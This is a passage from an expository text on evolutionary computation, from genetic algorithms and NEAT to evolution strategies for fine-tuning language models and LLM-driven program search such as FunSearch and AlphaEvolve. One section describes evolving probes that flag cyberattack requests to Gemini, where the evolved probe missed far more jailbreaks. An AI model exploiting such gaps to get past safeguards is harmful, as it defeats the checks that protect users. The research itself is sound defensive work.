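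Suppose strings have 11 bits, the crossover rate p_c is 0.6 and the mutation rate p_m is 0.01. Twenty strings fit a pattern with two fixed bits and score 20% above average. If the two bits are neighbours, the next generation should have at least 20 × 1.2 × 0.92 strings with the pattern, or about 22. If the bits are at opposite ends of the string, every crossover cut separates them, and the guaranteed number falls to about 9. Short patterns with good scores therefore tend to multiply. Many researchers concluded that genetic algorithms work by finding such patterns, called building blocks, and combining them into better and better strings.

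The theorem doesn't establish that. It covers one generation at a time, and f(H) changes as the population does. It is true of every scoring function, including deceptive ones, so it cannot explain why an algorithm succeeds on one problem and fails on another. It also treats recombination only as a source of damage, although the building-block account depends on recombination bringing good patterns together. Bäck and colleagues add that the theory favours encoding everything in bits, because this gives the most patterns per string tested, but that such an encoding can create peaks the original problem did not have.

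Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland tested the account in the early 1990s on a problem they had designed to suit it. They divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks, and a block earned points only when all its bits were 1. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 evaluations on average to complete the string, while hill climbing that flipped one random bit at a time needed about 6,200. When a string with one good block took over the population, the useless bits elsewhere in it spread too and displaced good blocks that had appeared in other strings. The experiment shows that good building blocks are not enough to make recombination efficient, though it does not show that recombination is useless.

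### Genetic programming

John Koza returned to Friedberg's aim of getting a computer to write programs, and his 1992 book made genetic programming widely known. He represented a program as a tree. In the tree for (x + 2) × y, the multiplication is at the top, with y on one branch and x + 2 on the other. Recombination replaces a randomly chosen branch of one parent with a branch of another, and the child is always a valid program if every operation can accept any input. The designer's choice of operations and inputs limits what the search can find, as any encoding does.

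One of Koza's introductory problems was to find a formula that fitted 20 points calculated from x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. The score was the total error over the points, so a roughly correct formula did better than a completely wrong one. The tree also partly answers Minsky's objection, because a branch is a group of instructions that work together, and recombination can move the whole group. However, selection still acts on the complete program, without measuring how much each branch contributed. The trees also tend to fill up with code that has no effect. The user doesn't have to know the formula, but does need to know the right output for a sample of inputs or have some other way of scoring the program's behaviour.

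### Evolving the structure of neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units. Recombining two networks is difficult because they can perform the same calculation with their units in a different order. If one network has useful units A, B and C and the other has C, B and A, their child could easily receive A, B and A and lose what C did.

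NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, deals with this by giving every new connection a number that offspring networks inherit. When two networks mate, the algorithm lines up the connections with the same number. NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units, and mutation changes weights and adds units and connections. A new unit usually makes a network worse until later mutations have tuned it. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and makes each network compete mainly within its own species, which gives a new structure time to improve.

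Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a cart that had to balance two poles of different lengths without any information about their speed. NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 169,000 for an earlier method that evolved only the weights of a fixed structure. The designer did not have to decide how complicated the controller should be, but still had to supply a score, based mostly on how long the poles stayed up.

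### Learning from scores alone

NEAT's networks were tiny by later standards. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied an evolution strategy to much larger ones. Their algorithm makes n altered copies of a network, tests them and then updates the original:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, summed over the n copies.

θ is the list of all the network's weights. εᵢ is a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The i-th copy has the weights θ + σεᵢ, so σ sets how far the copies are from the original. Fᵢ is the score of that copy, and α is the learning rate, which controls how far θ moves.

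Take a network with only two weights, θ = (2, 5), with σ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and four copies. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the random lists are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The copies are then (2.1, 5.1), (1.9, 4.9), (2.1, 4.9) and (1.9, 5.1). Suppose they score 12, 8, 11 and 9. The sum of Fᵢεᵢ is 12 − 8 + 11 − 9 = 6 for the first weight and 12 − 8 − 11 + 9 = 2 for the second. Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (15, 5), and multiplying by α gives (0.15, 0.05), so the new weights are (2.15, 5.05). The first weight changes more because raising it increased the score more.

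The numbers 15 and 5 are estimates of the slope, or gradient, of the score. Gradient descent gets the slope by calculus, usually through backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's calculations to find how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective. This requires every step between the weights and the objective to have a usable derivative. A score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no usable derivative, because a tiny change in a weight normally leaves the score unchanged.

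An evolution strategy can use such a score because it measures the average over many randomly altered copies of the network. Suppose a network has one weight and passes a test only if the weight is at least 1. At 0.9, the score and its slope are both 0. But if the copies' weights vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, about 16% of them pass, and around 0.95 about 31% would. The average rises smoothly even though the test has a sudden step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the slope of the average score is the expected value of Fε/σ, which can be estimated without differentiating F.

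Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, can also use a reward that has no derivative. It usually tries different actions and makes the rewarded ones more probable, which requires backpropagating through the network's action probabilities but not through the reward. An evolution strategy varies the network's weights instead and uses only the final score for each set of weights, so it needs no backpropagation.

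Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. The cores could work almost independently because each already had the random numbers the others used and needed to receive only their scores. On Atari video games, the strategy performed comparably to reinforcement learning but needed roughly three to ten times as much gameplay.

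In the same year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber evolved neural networks with about four million weights to play Atari games, using a simple genetic algorithm without recombination. The algorithm kept the best few networks in each generation and made children by adding random noise to their weights, an approach they called deep neuroevolution. On a few of the games, even randomly guessing the weights did better than an established reinforcement-learning algorithm, so some of these results may show that the games were easier than people had thought.

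### Why gradient methods pulled ahead

Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in a network with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs, whereas each evaluation in an evolution strategy produces a single number, however many weights there are. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), the random sideways part of an update is about √((d − 1)/n) times as large as the part that points uphill, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of copies. The ratio is about 17 for three million weights and 10,000 copies, and about 15,000 for seven billion weights and 30 copies.

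The tasks that made neural networks successful also suited gradient-based training. With a million labelled photographs, or a large body of text in which to predict the next word, researchers could write a differentiable objective straight away. Since they could compute the gradient, they had little reason to estimate it by trial and error. Where they lacked a differentiable objective, as in games, reinforcement learning usually needed fewer trials than evolutionary algorithms. By the time language models had billions of weights, most people assumed that searching all of them at random was hopeless.

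Language models also created the conditions for a revival. After pretraining on a large body of text, a model can already solve some of the problems it will face, so the search starts from partial success. Developers often have only a score for the finished answer, with no information about which words were to blame for a mistake. They also have a great deal of hardware that is good at running models, and an evolution strategy does nothing else. (Another line of work leaves the weights alone and has the language model write the variations.)

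### Fine-tuning language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the 2017 update, with small changes, to every weight in seven language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used only 30 copies per step. OpenAI's 2017 work used far more copies, on much smaller networks. Its largest population was 1,440 according to Sarkar and colleagues, and 10,000 according to Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues' program stores a seed for each copy's random noise instead of the noise itself. It adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, tests the model and then subtracts the noise. It standardises the scores in each step by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each copy always chooses its most probable next word, so any difference in score comes from the weights.

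The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. With the same number of evaluations for every method, the evolution strategy did best on all seven models. It improved accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO.

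Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got a different ranking. They tested two small models on four sets of problems, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were no more than 3 or 4 points, but on Countdown with a Llama model of one billion weights, GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%. For that model, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for the evolution strategy and at most 14.5% for GRPO, so the studies differed mainly in their GRPO results. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the software, the settings or the method of evaluation may account for the difference. Whatever the cause, the evolution strategy's large advantage in the original study is not a dependable estimate.

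Later comparisons found smaller differences between the two methods. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-weight model on four separate tasks. After 300 steps, the evolution strategy led GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave the two methods equal computation and found that the better method depended on how many attempts the model could make. After training on hard mathematics, a 1.5-billion-weight model solved 52.9% of test problems at the first attempt with GRPO and 49.9% with the evolution strategy. With 32 attempts at each problem, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead, at 78.9% to 78.0%. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few ways of answering, whereas the evolution strategy preserves more variety. On their largest model, with seven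 billion weights, training on school mathematics with the evolution strategy slightly lowered average first-attempt accuracy.

### Forgetting

A model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues tested a model on everyday reasoning while they trained it on Countdown. With the evolution strategy, accuracy on everyday reasoning kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving, and ended about 10% below its best value, while with GRPO it stayed level. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, its instruction-following score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

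The evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in a space of four billion weights hardly affect performance on the task, so noise accumulates in them unchecked. The squared distance grows as α²dT/N, where T is the number of steps and N the number of copies. More copies would reduce the drift but require more computation.

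Ba and colleagues found similarly large movements in the weights but little forgetting. They could undo the smallest weight changes, which made up most of the total number, without much effect on the trained task. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues trained for too long on too few examples. Both studies that found forgetting used only 200 examples per task, but GRPO caused much less forgetting with the same examples, so a small training set cannot be the whole explanation.

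### How 30 copies can be enough

One possible explanation is that good solutions are common near a pretrained model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) randomly changes a large model's weights many times, keeps the copies that do best on a task and combines their answers by voting. This was competitive with standard training methods. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or exceeded most of the gains on reasoning tasks without changing any weights. They made the model's answers more varied by adding random numbers to its scores for possible next words, then selected and voted as before. The gains from voting are therefore weak evidence that better models are common near the pretrained one.

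Dailey and colleagues found that early in training, some of the 30 copies did better than the original model. Later, every copy did worse, yet the model kept improving. The same thing happened with a small image-recognition network. An algorithm that keeps the better of parent and child, as Rechenberg's did, would have stopped improving once every copy was worse than its parent.

In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of a given σ all have nearly the same length. Once the model is good, a change of that length damages every copy by a similar amount, but the small differences in damage still show which directions are better. Averaging then cancels much of the noise. With the settings in these experiments, the combined step is only about an eleventh as long as the change to each copy. If damage grows with the square of the distance, as in the mathematical model that Dailey and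 colleagues use, the combined step does about 1/120 of the damage. This is close to Beyer's idea of genetic repair. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the model a short way towards the best of the 30 copies, it still improved, but more slowly.

Researchers have not settled how few copies are enough. Ba and colleagues report that larger models need smaller populations. At three billion weights, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64, but the model started out so good at the task that there was little room for a difference. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of very small populations to standardising the scores. With two copies, scores of 51 and 50 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 90 and 10, so the size of the difference is lost. When standardisation was turned off, runs with two copies that had collapsed no longer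 did so. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct search over all the weights is ineffective and unstable at this scale and should be replaced by search in a much smaller space.

### Larger populations and looser goals

Sarkar and colleagues instead made very large populations practical. Their algorithm, EGGROLL, builds the random change to each table of weights from two thin strips of random numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Many copies can share most of their computation, which made training about a hundred times faster for large populations. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that this shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the sampling noise at that width, although they construct an artificial problem in which it pushes the search away from the best solution. Their improved version needs one test per random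 change instead of EGGROLL's two. They tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights, comparing it with EGGROLL but not with reinforcement learning.

Sarkar and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm with a population of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic. Rounding to whole numbers leaves no useful derivatives, so ordinary backpropagation would not work. The model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a more conventional network they trained with a basic form of gradient descent. Because the two networks differed in design as well as training, the comparison shows that the method works but not that it is better in general.

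A score can also depend on behaviour that is awkward to express as a gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to judge correctly whether it knows something. The score has to compare two separate outputs, the model's answer to a question and its answer about whether it knows, whereas standard training works on one example at a time. An evolution strategy needs only the result of the comparison.

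In principle a person could provide the score, since the algorithm doesn't use any information about how it was produced, but training of this kind requires too many judgements for that to be practical. In the main experiments by Dailey and colleagues, each of 30 copies answered 800 questions in each of 500 steps, or 12 million answers in total. A person marking one answer every ten seconds without a break would need nearly four years to finish.

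## Selection by an automatic test

When a program can score candidates, nobody has to know beforehand what a good one looks like. Designing Schwefel's nozzle was a problem of this kind, and two later electronics experiments produced equally odd designs.

### Thompson's tone detector

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that tells a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and wiring depend on a string of bits that the user loads. It had to give a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. One cycle lasts a thousandth of a second for the lower tone and a ten-thousandth for the higher, and an engineer would normally time the cycles with a clock. Thompson provided no clock, and the chip's cells switch within billionths of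 a second, far too fast for any single cell to time a tone.

The genotype had 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, and the population had 50 members. For each test, the computer loaded the candidate's bits onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the outputs for the two tones, so a circuit whose outputs differed only slightly still received a small positive score.

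Thompson had to adjust this score before it worked. Because of a quirk in the measuring equipment, a circuit that passed its input straight to its output appeared slightly sensitive to frequency, and the whole search could have converged on such useless circuits. He weighted the two tones a little differently so that these circuits scored zero.

After two to three weeks and about 4,000 generations, the circuit separated the tones cleanly. To find out how, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at a fixed value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of those had no chain of connections to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them fixed. They must have acted through some physical side effect, perhaps the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts of the chip. Engineers try to design digital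 circuits so that such effects don't matter, but selection favoured circuits that used them because they scored better.

The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon it had evolved on. When Thompson loaded the same bits into another corner of the chip, the score fell by about 7%, but it recovered within another hundred generations. The circuit worked over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range the chip had been exposed to during the experiment, and deteriorated outside it. The score did not reward circuits for working on other chips or outside that temperature range, so selection could not favour circuits that did.

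### NASA's evolved antenna

Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden used evolution to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission that launched three small satellites in March 2006. The mission's engineers had specified the two radio frequencies, the signal strength in different directions, the maximum size and the weight, but not the shape. The genotype was a short list of instructions for forming wire, such as extending it by a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how each antenna would behave, and the score combined the power it would reflect back into the transmitter with any shortfall in signal strength. Because a workshop cannot bend wire perfectly, the program also tested slightly distorted versions of the designs.

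The evolved antennas look like bent paper clips. After the team had produced one that met the requirements, the mission moved to a lower orbit, where the satellites needed coverage in other directions. The team changed the score and the set of permitted shapes, and had a new prototype within about a month. Each satellite carried two antennas, and Hornby and colleagues reported an efficiency of 93% for an evolved pair, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional antennas that a contractor had designed for the mission. A single comparison with one human design does not show that evolution generally beats antenna engineers. The quick redesign may be the more useful result, since the team could respond to a new requirement by changing the score instead of working out a new shape.

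### FunSearch

Thompson's bits and Lohn's wire instructions still made sense after a random change, but ordinary computer code usually doesn't. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticEvolve* that genetic programming changes code without any knowledge of what it computes, so most of the variants are useless. A language model trained on large amounts of code can instead propose changes a programmer might try. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, uses a language model as the variation operator and keeps the rest of the evolutionary loop.

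Its best-known result concerns a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set, and the largest cap set in the 81-card deck has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards. Nobody knows how large the biggest cap set would then be, but a program can check whether any proposed collection is a cap set and count its cards.

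In FunSearch, the language model writes a short function that calculates each card's priority, rather than listing cards directly. A fixed program written by the user goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one to a collection unless it would complete a set. Only the priority function evolves, starting from one that treats all cards alike. Its score is the size of the final collection.

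The search then repeats the following steps:

1. FunSearch keeps every working function, with its score, in a program database. The database consists of separate populations, called islands.
2. It picks an island and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and, among functions that score the same, shorter code.
3. It builds a prompt that shows the worse function as version 0 and the better one as version 1, followed by the first line of an empty version 2.
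4. The language model completes version 2. It may alter one of the earlier versions, combine them or write something different.
5. An automatic evaluator runs the new function and discards it if it crashes or takes too long. Otherwise the function and its score go into the same island.

Many copies of the model and the evaluator run at once. Every few hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good function from one of the remaining islands. Keeping the islands separate prevents an early success from filling the whole database with its descendants. The language model's weights do not change during the search, so everything learned about the problem is stored in the database.

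With eight features, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, while the largest known before had 496. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, finding it once would take about 35 runs on average. The mathematical result still holds, since anyone can check it, but a single run would probably not find it.

### AlphaEvolve

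Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a successor to FunSearch that combines Gemini, the company's family of language models, with automatic evaluators. The system can edit whole files in several programming languages, while FunSearch evolved one short function at a time. A fast model writes most of the candidates, and a stronger one contributes fewer, better ones. The prompt contains background on the problem and earlier programs with their scores, and the model replies with edits to one of those programs. The evaluator can return several scores, and it can run tests that need little compute first so that bad candidates don't reach the ones that need more. The database combines islands with a method that keeps the best program of each of several kinds.

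AlphaEvolve's launch results included a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication schemes, rather than a scheme itself, and the program's score depended on how few multiplications its best scheme needed. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Inside Google, it produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers in the company's data centres and a 23% speedup in one of the calculations used to train Gemini.

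A year later, Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) listed many more uses. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of test problems for which it found workable plans from 14% to over 88%. Its changes to a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Google also built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next generation of AI chips. Among outside customers, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic shortened its routes by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year.

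*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for selected customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search ran for three weeks and tried nearly 6,000 programs, while the retailer Coolblue needed only 200 iterations to reduce the error of its sales forecasts by over 5%.

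These figures come from Google and its customers. They mostly compare a new program with the one it replaced, so they do not show what other search methods, or a few more weeks of an engineer's time, would have achieved. Peran and colleagues add that outsiders cannot replicate the results inside Google, because the software and infrastructure are private. It is also hard to tell how much the search contributed to a result. One customer, a laboratory at Old Dominion University, reported that AlphaEvolve had rediscovered a published formula for death rates in old age without prior knowledge of the literature. But the formula dates from the 1990s, and the language model's vast training text may well have included it, even if nobody put it in the prompt.

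Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve make some independent tests possible. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used one called OpenEvolve on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The aim is to place as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine cells where they cross. Each candidate program outputs two grids. If the first grid obeys the rule, it earns a point for each one it contains. The evaluator doubles that score if the grid equals the best so far and quadruples it if the grid beats the best. If the first grid breaks the rule, the program scores −1. The second grid may break the rule. To give some credit to programs that are getting close, the evaluator awards this grid up to half a point for having fewer violations than expected for its number of ones.

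In three cases the search found a grid with as many ones as the proven upper limit allows, which settled the maximum at 116 ones for an 11 by 21 grid, 121 for 11 by 22 and 132 for 12 by 22. Each case cost no more than about $30. The search also produced grids for 41 other open cases. It found the maximum in only four of seven cases where the answer was already known, so some of the 41 grids can probably be improved. Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier published grids for the open cases, so the new ones did not have to improve on another method's results.

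### How much the evolution contributes

Several parts of a system like AlphaEvolve could explain its success. The language model has already learned many good techniques, and the evaluator picks out the best of a large number of attempts. Later attempts build on earlier ones, and a population preserves several lines of development at once. Repeatedly giving a model the same problem and keeping the best answer uses only the language model and the evaluator, and would not normally count as evolution.

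Alexander Novikov and colleagues tested whether building on earlier programs helped their system, AlphaEvolve, in their 2025 technical paper. In one version, they gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of its improved descendants. This version did worse than the full system on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and a geometrical problem about packing spheres. But it removed both inheritance and the population, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single line of descent would have been enough.

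Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used no population. The task was to fit a given number of circles, of any sizes, into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. In each round, a language model was given the best solver so far, its scores and the last 12 ideas, and wrote a complete replacement. The new solver was kept only if its total score was higher. The run took about eight hours on a home computer, cost $27.72 and beat the published records for 10 of 12 numbers of circles, by 2.4% to 5.4%.

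The study did not include a run with a population, so it cannot show whether one would have done better than a single line of descent. The simple solver that Sander started with had already beaten all ten records before the first round. Over the 12 targets, the old records add up to about 57.39, the starting solver reached 59.39 and the final result was 59.98. More than three quarters of the improvement on the records therefore came before the model had changed anything. The last nine rounds cost $22.76 and added only about 0.02. The study shows that these records were easy to beat and that one line of descent can still improve a good solver somewhat.

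*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. Smith first tried to replace evolution with scientific reasoning, building an agent that writes down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changes its program, tests it and then explains any difference between the prediction and the result. The agent had to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Its algorithm separated real sequences from shuffled ones better than STREME, a standard tool. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.842 over 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for STREME.

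The agent needed about 2,100 calls to the language model, whereas FunSearch generated two million programs for one of its mathematical problems. The two searches used different models on different problems, so these numbers cannot show that reasoning about failures is more efficient than evolution. Smith first took them as a sign that it is, but the results of his later tests of the agent were evidence against this.

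He set up ten versions of the loop, most of which lacked some part of the scientific procedure, and ran each ten times for at least 15 rounds. For comparison, he had the same model write programs independently, without feedback. These programs averaged 0.76 on the search benchmark, and the best of 15 could be expected to score about 0.846. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat that. The complete scientific procedure averaged 0.803 and used more than seven times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as 15 independent attempts. The simplest version did best, at 0.891. It received only the problem, a description of the test, a baseline program and its own last attempt.

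On real DNA data that the search had not used, the advantage of the simple loop disappeared. Its best program scored 0.874, the best independent attempt 0.876 and the best program from the complete procedure 0.877. Programs from three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve, scored between 0.85 and 0.86, while one program from a modified CodeEvolve scored 0.882. Smith concludes that such systems mostly extract and recombine what the language model already contains.

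His evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The independent attempt that did best on the new data, out of nearly 200, scored only a middling 0.802 on the search benchmark, so someone choosing a program by its search score would not have picked it. The study also covers only one problem and one language model. Still, it shows that any claim for an evolutionary system should include a comparison with the best of an equal number of independent attempts, since that baseline is easy to produce and can be hard to beat.

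Peng and colleagues kept the population but changed what happens between evaluations. In their system, a language-model agent runs each island and can write small experiments on its current program before submitting it. They compared this system with OpenEvolve and with an otherwise identical system without experiments, on packing items into bins as they arrive and scheduling jobs in a workshop. With each of three language models, the agents that could experiment produced the best programs on average, both on the hidden test cases and on new ones. They also matched the final quality of the other systems with far fewer formal evaluations. Since both of Peng and colleagues' systems had the same islands and archive, the gain must have come from better-informed variation.

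This result fits poorly with Smith's advice to spend money on more attempts instead of more deliberation. Peng and colleagues also cite a study of the Vesper system, which found that with a fixed number of tokens, thinking longer about fewer candidates worked better. Part of the difference may be that an agent that experiments learns new facts about its program, whereas Smith's agent spent much of its effort rereading and writing about results it already had. The comparisons give good evidence that the language model's knowledge and the automatic test both help. Building on earlier attempts helps in some problems, and the separate contribution of a population remains largely unmeasured.

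### When the search score exaggerates the gain

Even with a good evaluator, a search can appear to make more progress than it has. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect, with little computation, when somebody asks Gemini for help with a cyberattack. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes a request. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, the attention probe, and tried about 2,500 others. Each design's score was a weighted error rate on a validation set, meaning examples that the probes had not trained on.

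On separate test data, the search cut the weighted error from 3.53% to 2.53%, closing about half of the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe. Much of the gain came from long prompts. The original probe missed 88% of the attacks hidden in them, and the evolved one missed about 5%. AlphaEvolve found a version of an idea the researchers had also developed by hand, which is to judge a prompt by its most suspicious part instead of by an average. The researchers' best designs had test errors of 2.50% and 2.64%, and the differences from AlphaEvolve's result were well within the uncertainty.

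But the improvement on the test data was smaller than expected from the search score. One reason is that training begins from random weights, so some probes get a lucky start. Suppose 2,500 people each toss a fair coin 100 times. The best of them will probably get about 67 heads, even though the coins are all the same, and about 50 on the next attempt. A search that always keeps the highest measured score selects for luck as well as real improvement. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in the search error was mostly luck. They reduced the problem by training each design several times from different random weights.

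What the score leaves out can also get worse. The search score did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The original probe missed 2.4% of the jailbreaks in the test data, and the evolved one missed 11.3%. The score also ignored false alarms on long, harmless prompts, which rose from zero to 1.7%. These figures describe individual probes and come with considerable uncertainty, but they are a good reason to follow the researchers' advice to track measures that the search is not optimising. In Smith's DNA experiments, too, one run's programs got worse on real data while their search score kept rising. (A search can also exploit outright mistakes in an evaluator, which is a separate problem from luck and omissions.)

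### What the evaluator requires

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius write that an AlphaEvolve customer must provide a working program to start from, with the parts that may change marked, and an evaluator, a script that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The evaluator must be deterministic, meaning that the same program always gets the same score. Peran and colleagues observe that the successes so far are mostly on problems that can be evaluated quickly and reliably, such as packing, routing and scheduling.

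The user therefore still has to specify the goal fully enough for a computer to apply it thousands of times without help. For cap sets this takes a few lines of code, and the score measures exactly what the mathematicians wanted. Specifying the goal is harder for a retailer like Coolblue, which needed forecasts for both the coming week and the coming month and preferred surplus stock to empty shelves. Its evaluator combined the two periods and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low. The right size for that penalty depends on what the company thinks a disappointed customer costs, and AlphaEvolve could only use the penalty it was given.

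## Selection by people, and by models that imitate their judgement

Coolblue could state its penalty as a number, but there may be no such number for a drawing, a melody or a soup. People can still often say which of two versions they prefer, and interactive evolution relies on that ability. A person looks at, listens to or tastes the candidates and picks the parents of the next generation, and the program copies and varies them.

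Dawkins's program grew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numbers. It drew a parent with its mutated children, and the user chose which child to breed from next. Dawkins expected the figures to keep looking like trees and was surprised when some began to resemble insects. Once he saw a faint resemblance, he could breed for it, so he found his goal partway through the search.

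Nine numbers and a fixed drawing rule can produce only a limited range of figures. Karl Sims loosened this limit in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991) by using formulas as genotypes. Each formula takes the coordinates of a point and gives its colour. Mutation can replace part of a formula with a longer expression, so the images can become more intricate as the user keeps choosing. Hideyuki Takagi's survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) covered uses in music, industrial design, food, data mining and many other fields. It also covered the fitting of hearing aids, which suits the method well because only the wearer knows how the device sounds.

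People can also learn what they want by looking at candidates. Parmee (2002), in *Improving problem definition through interactive evolutionary computation*, compares early engineering design to a family's search for a house in a new city. The family starts with a maximum price and a favourite district, then raises the price or drops the district after seeing what is for sale. Parmee wants designers likewise to use the early results of an evolutionary search to change the variables, limits and objectives before they search again. This is useful, but it does not fit Valiant's theory, which requires the evaluator to stay fixed.

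### The limit set by fatigue

Takagi identified fatigue as the main obstacle. People get tired or bored, so a session usually lasts only 10 or 20 generations. A user who sees 15 images per generation for 20 generations judges 300 images. An automatic run with 150 candidates and 30,000 generations makes 4.5 million evaluations. Even at one second per image, a person would need 1,250 hours to judge that many, or about 31 40-hour weeks.

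The user's choices also carry little information. Someone who picks one of 15 images in each of 20 rounds can make 15²⁰ different sequences of choices, or about 3.3 × 10²³. There are 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible strings of the weasel phrase's length, so 20 such choices could not single out an arbitrary string, however good the user's judgement. Most of the structure in the result has to come from the encoding. Interactive evolution is therefore practical only when a fair share of the candidates are already worth looking at.

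### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, got around fatigue by dividing the work among many users. Each image comes from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The program gives the network a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the network returns the point's brightness and, for some images, its colour. The program repeats this for every point to draw the image.

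The units in a CPPN use functions that create regular patterns. The bell curve e^(−x²), for example, has the same value at x and −x, so a pattern built from it alone has matching left and right halves. A sine wave makes a pattern repeat. The networks start with one hidden unit and five connections, and NEAT adds more over the generations.

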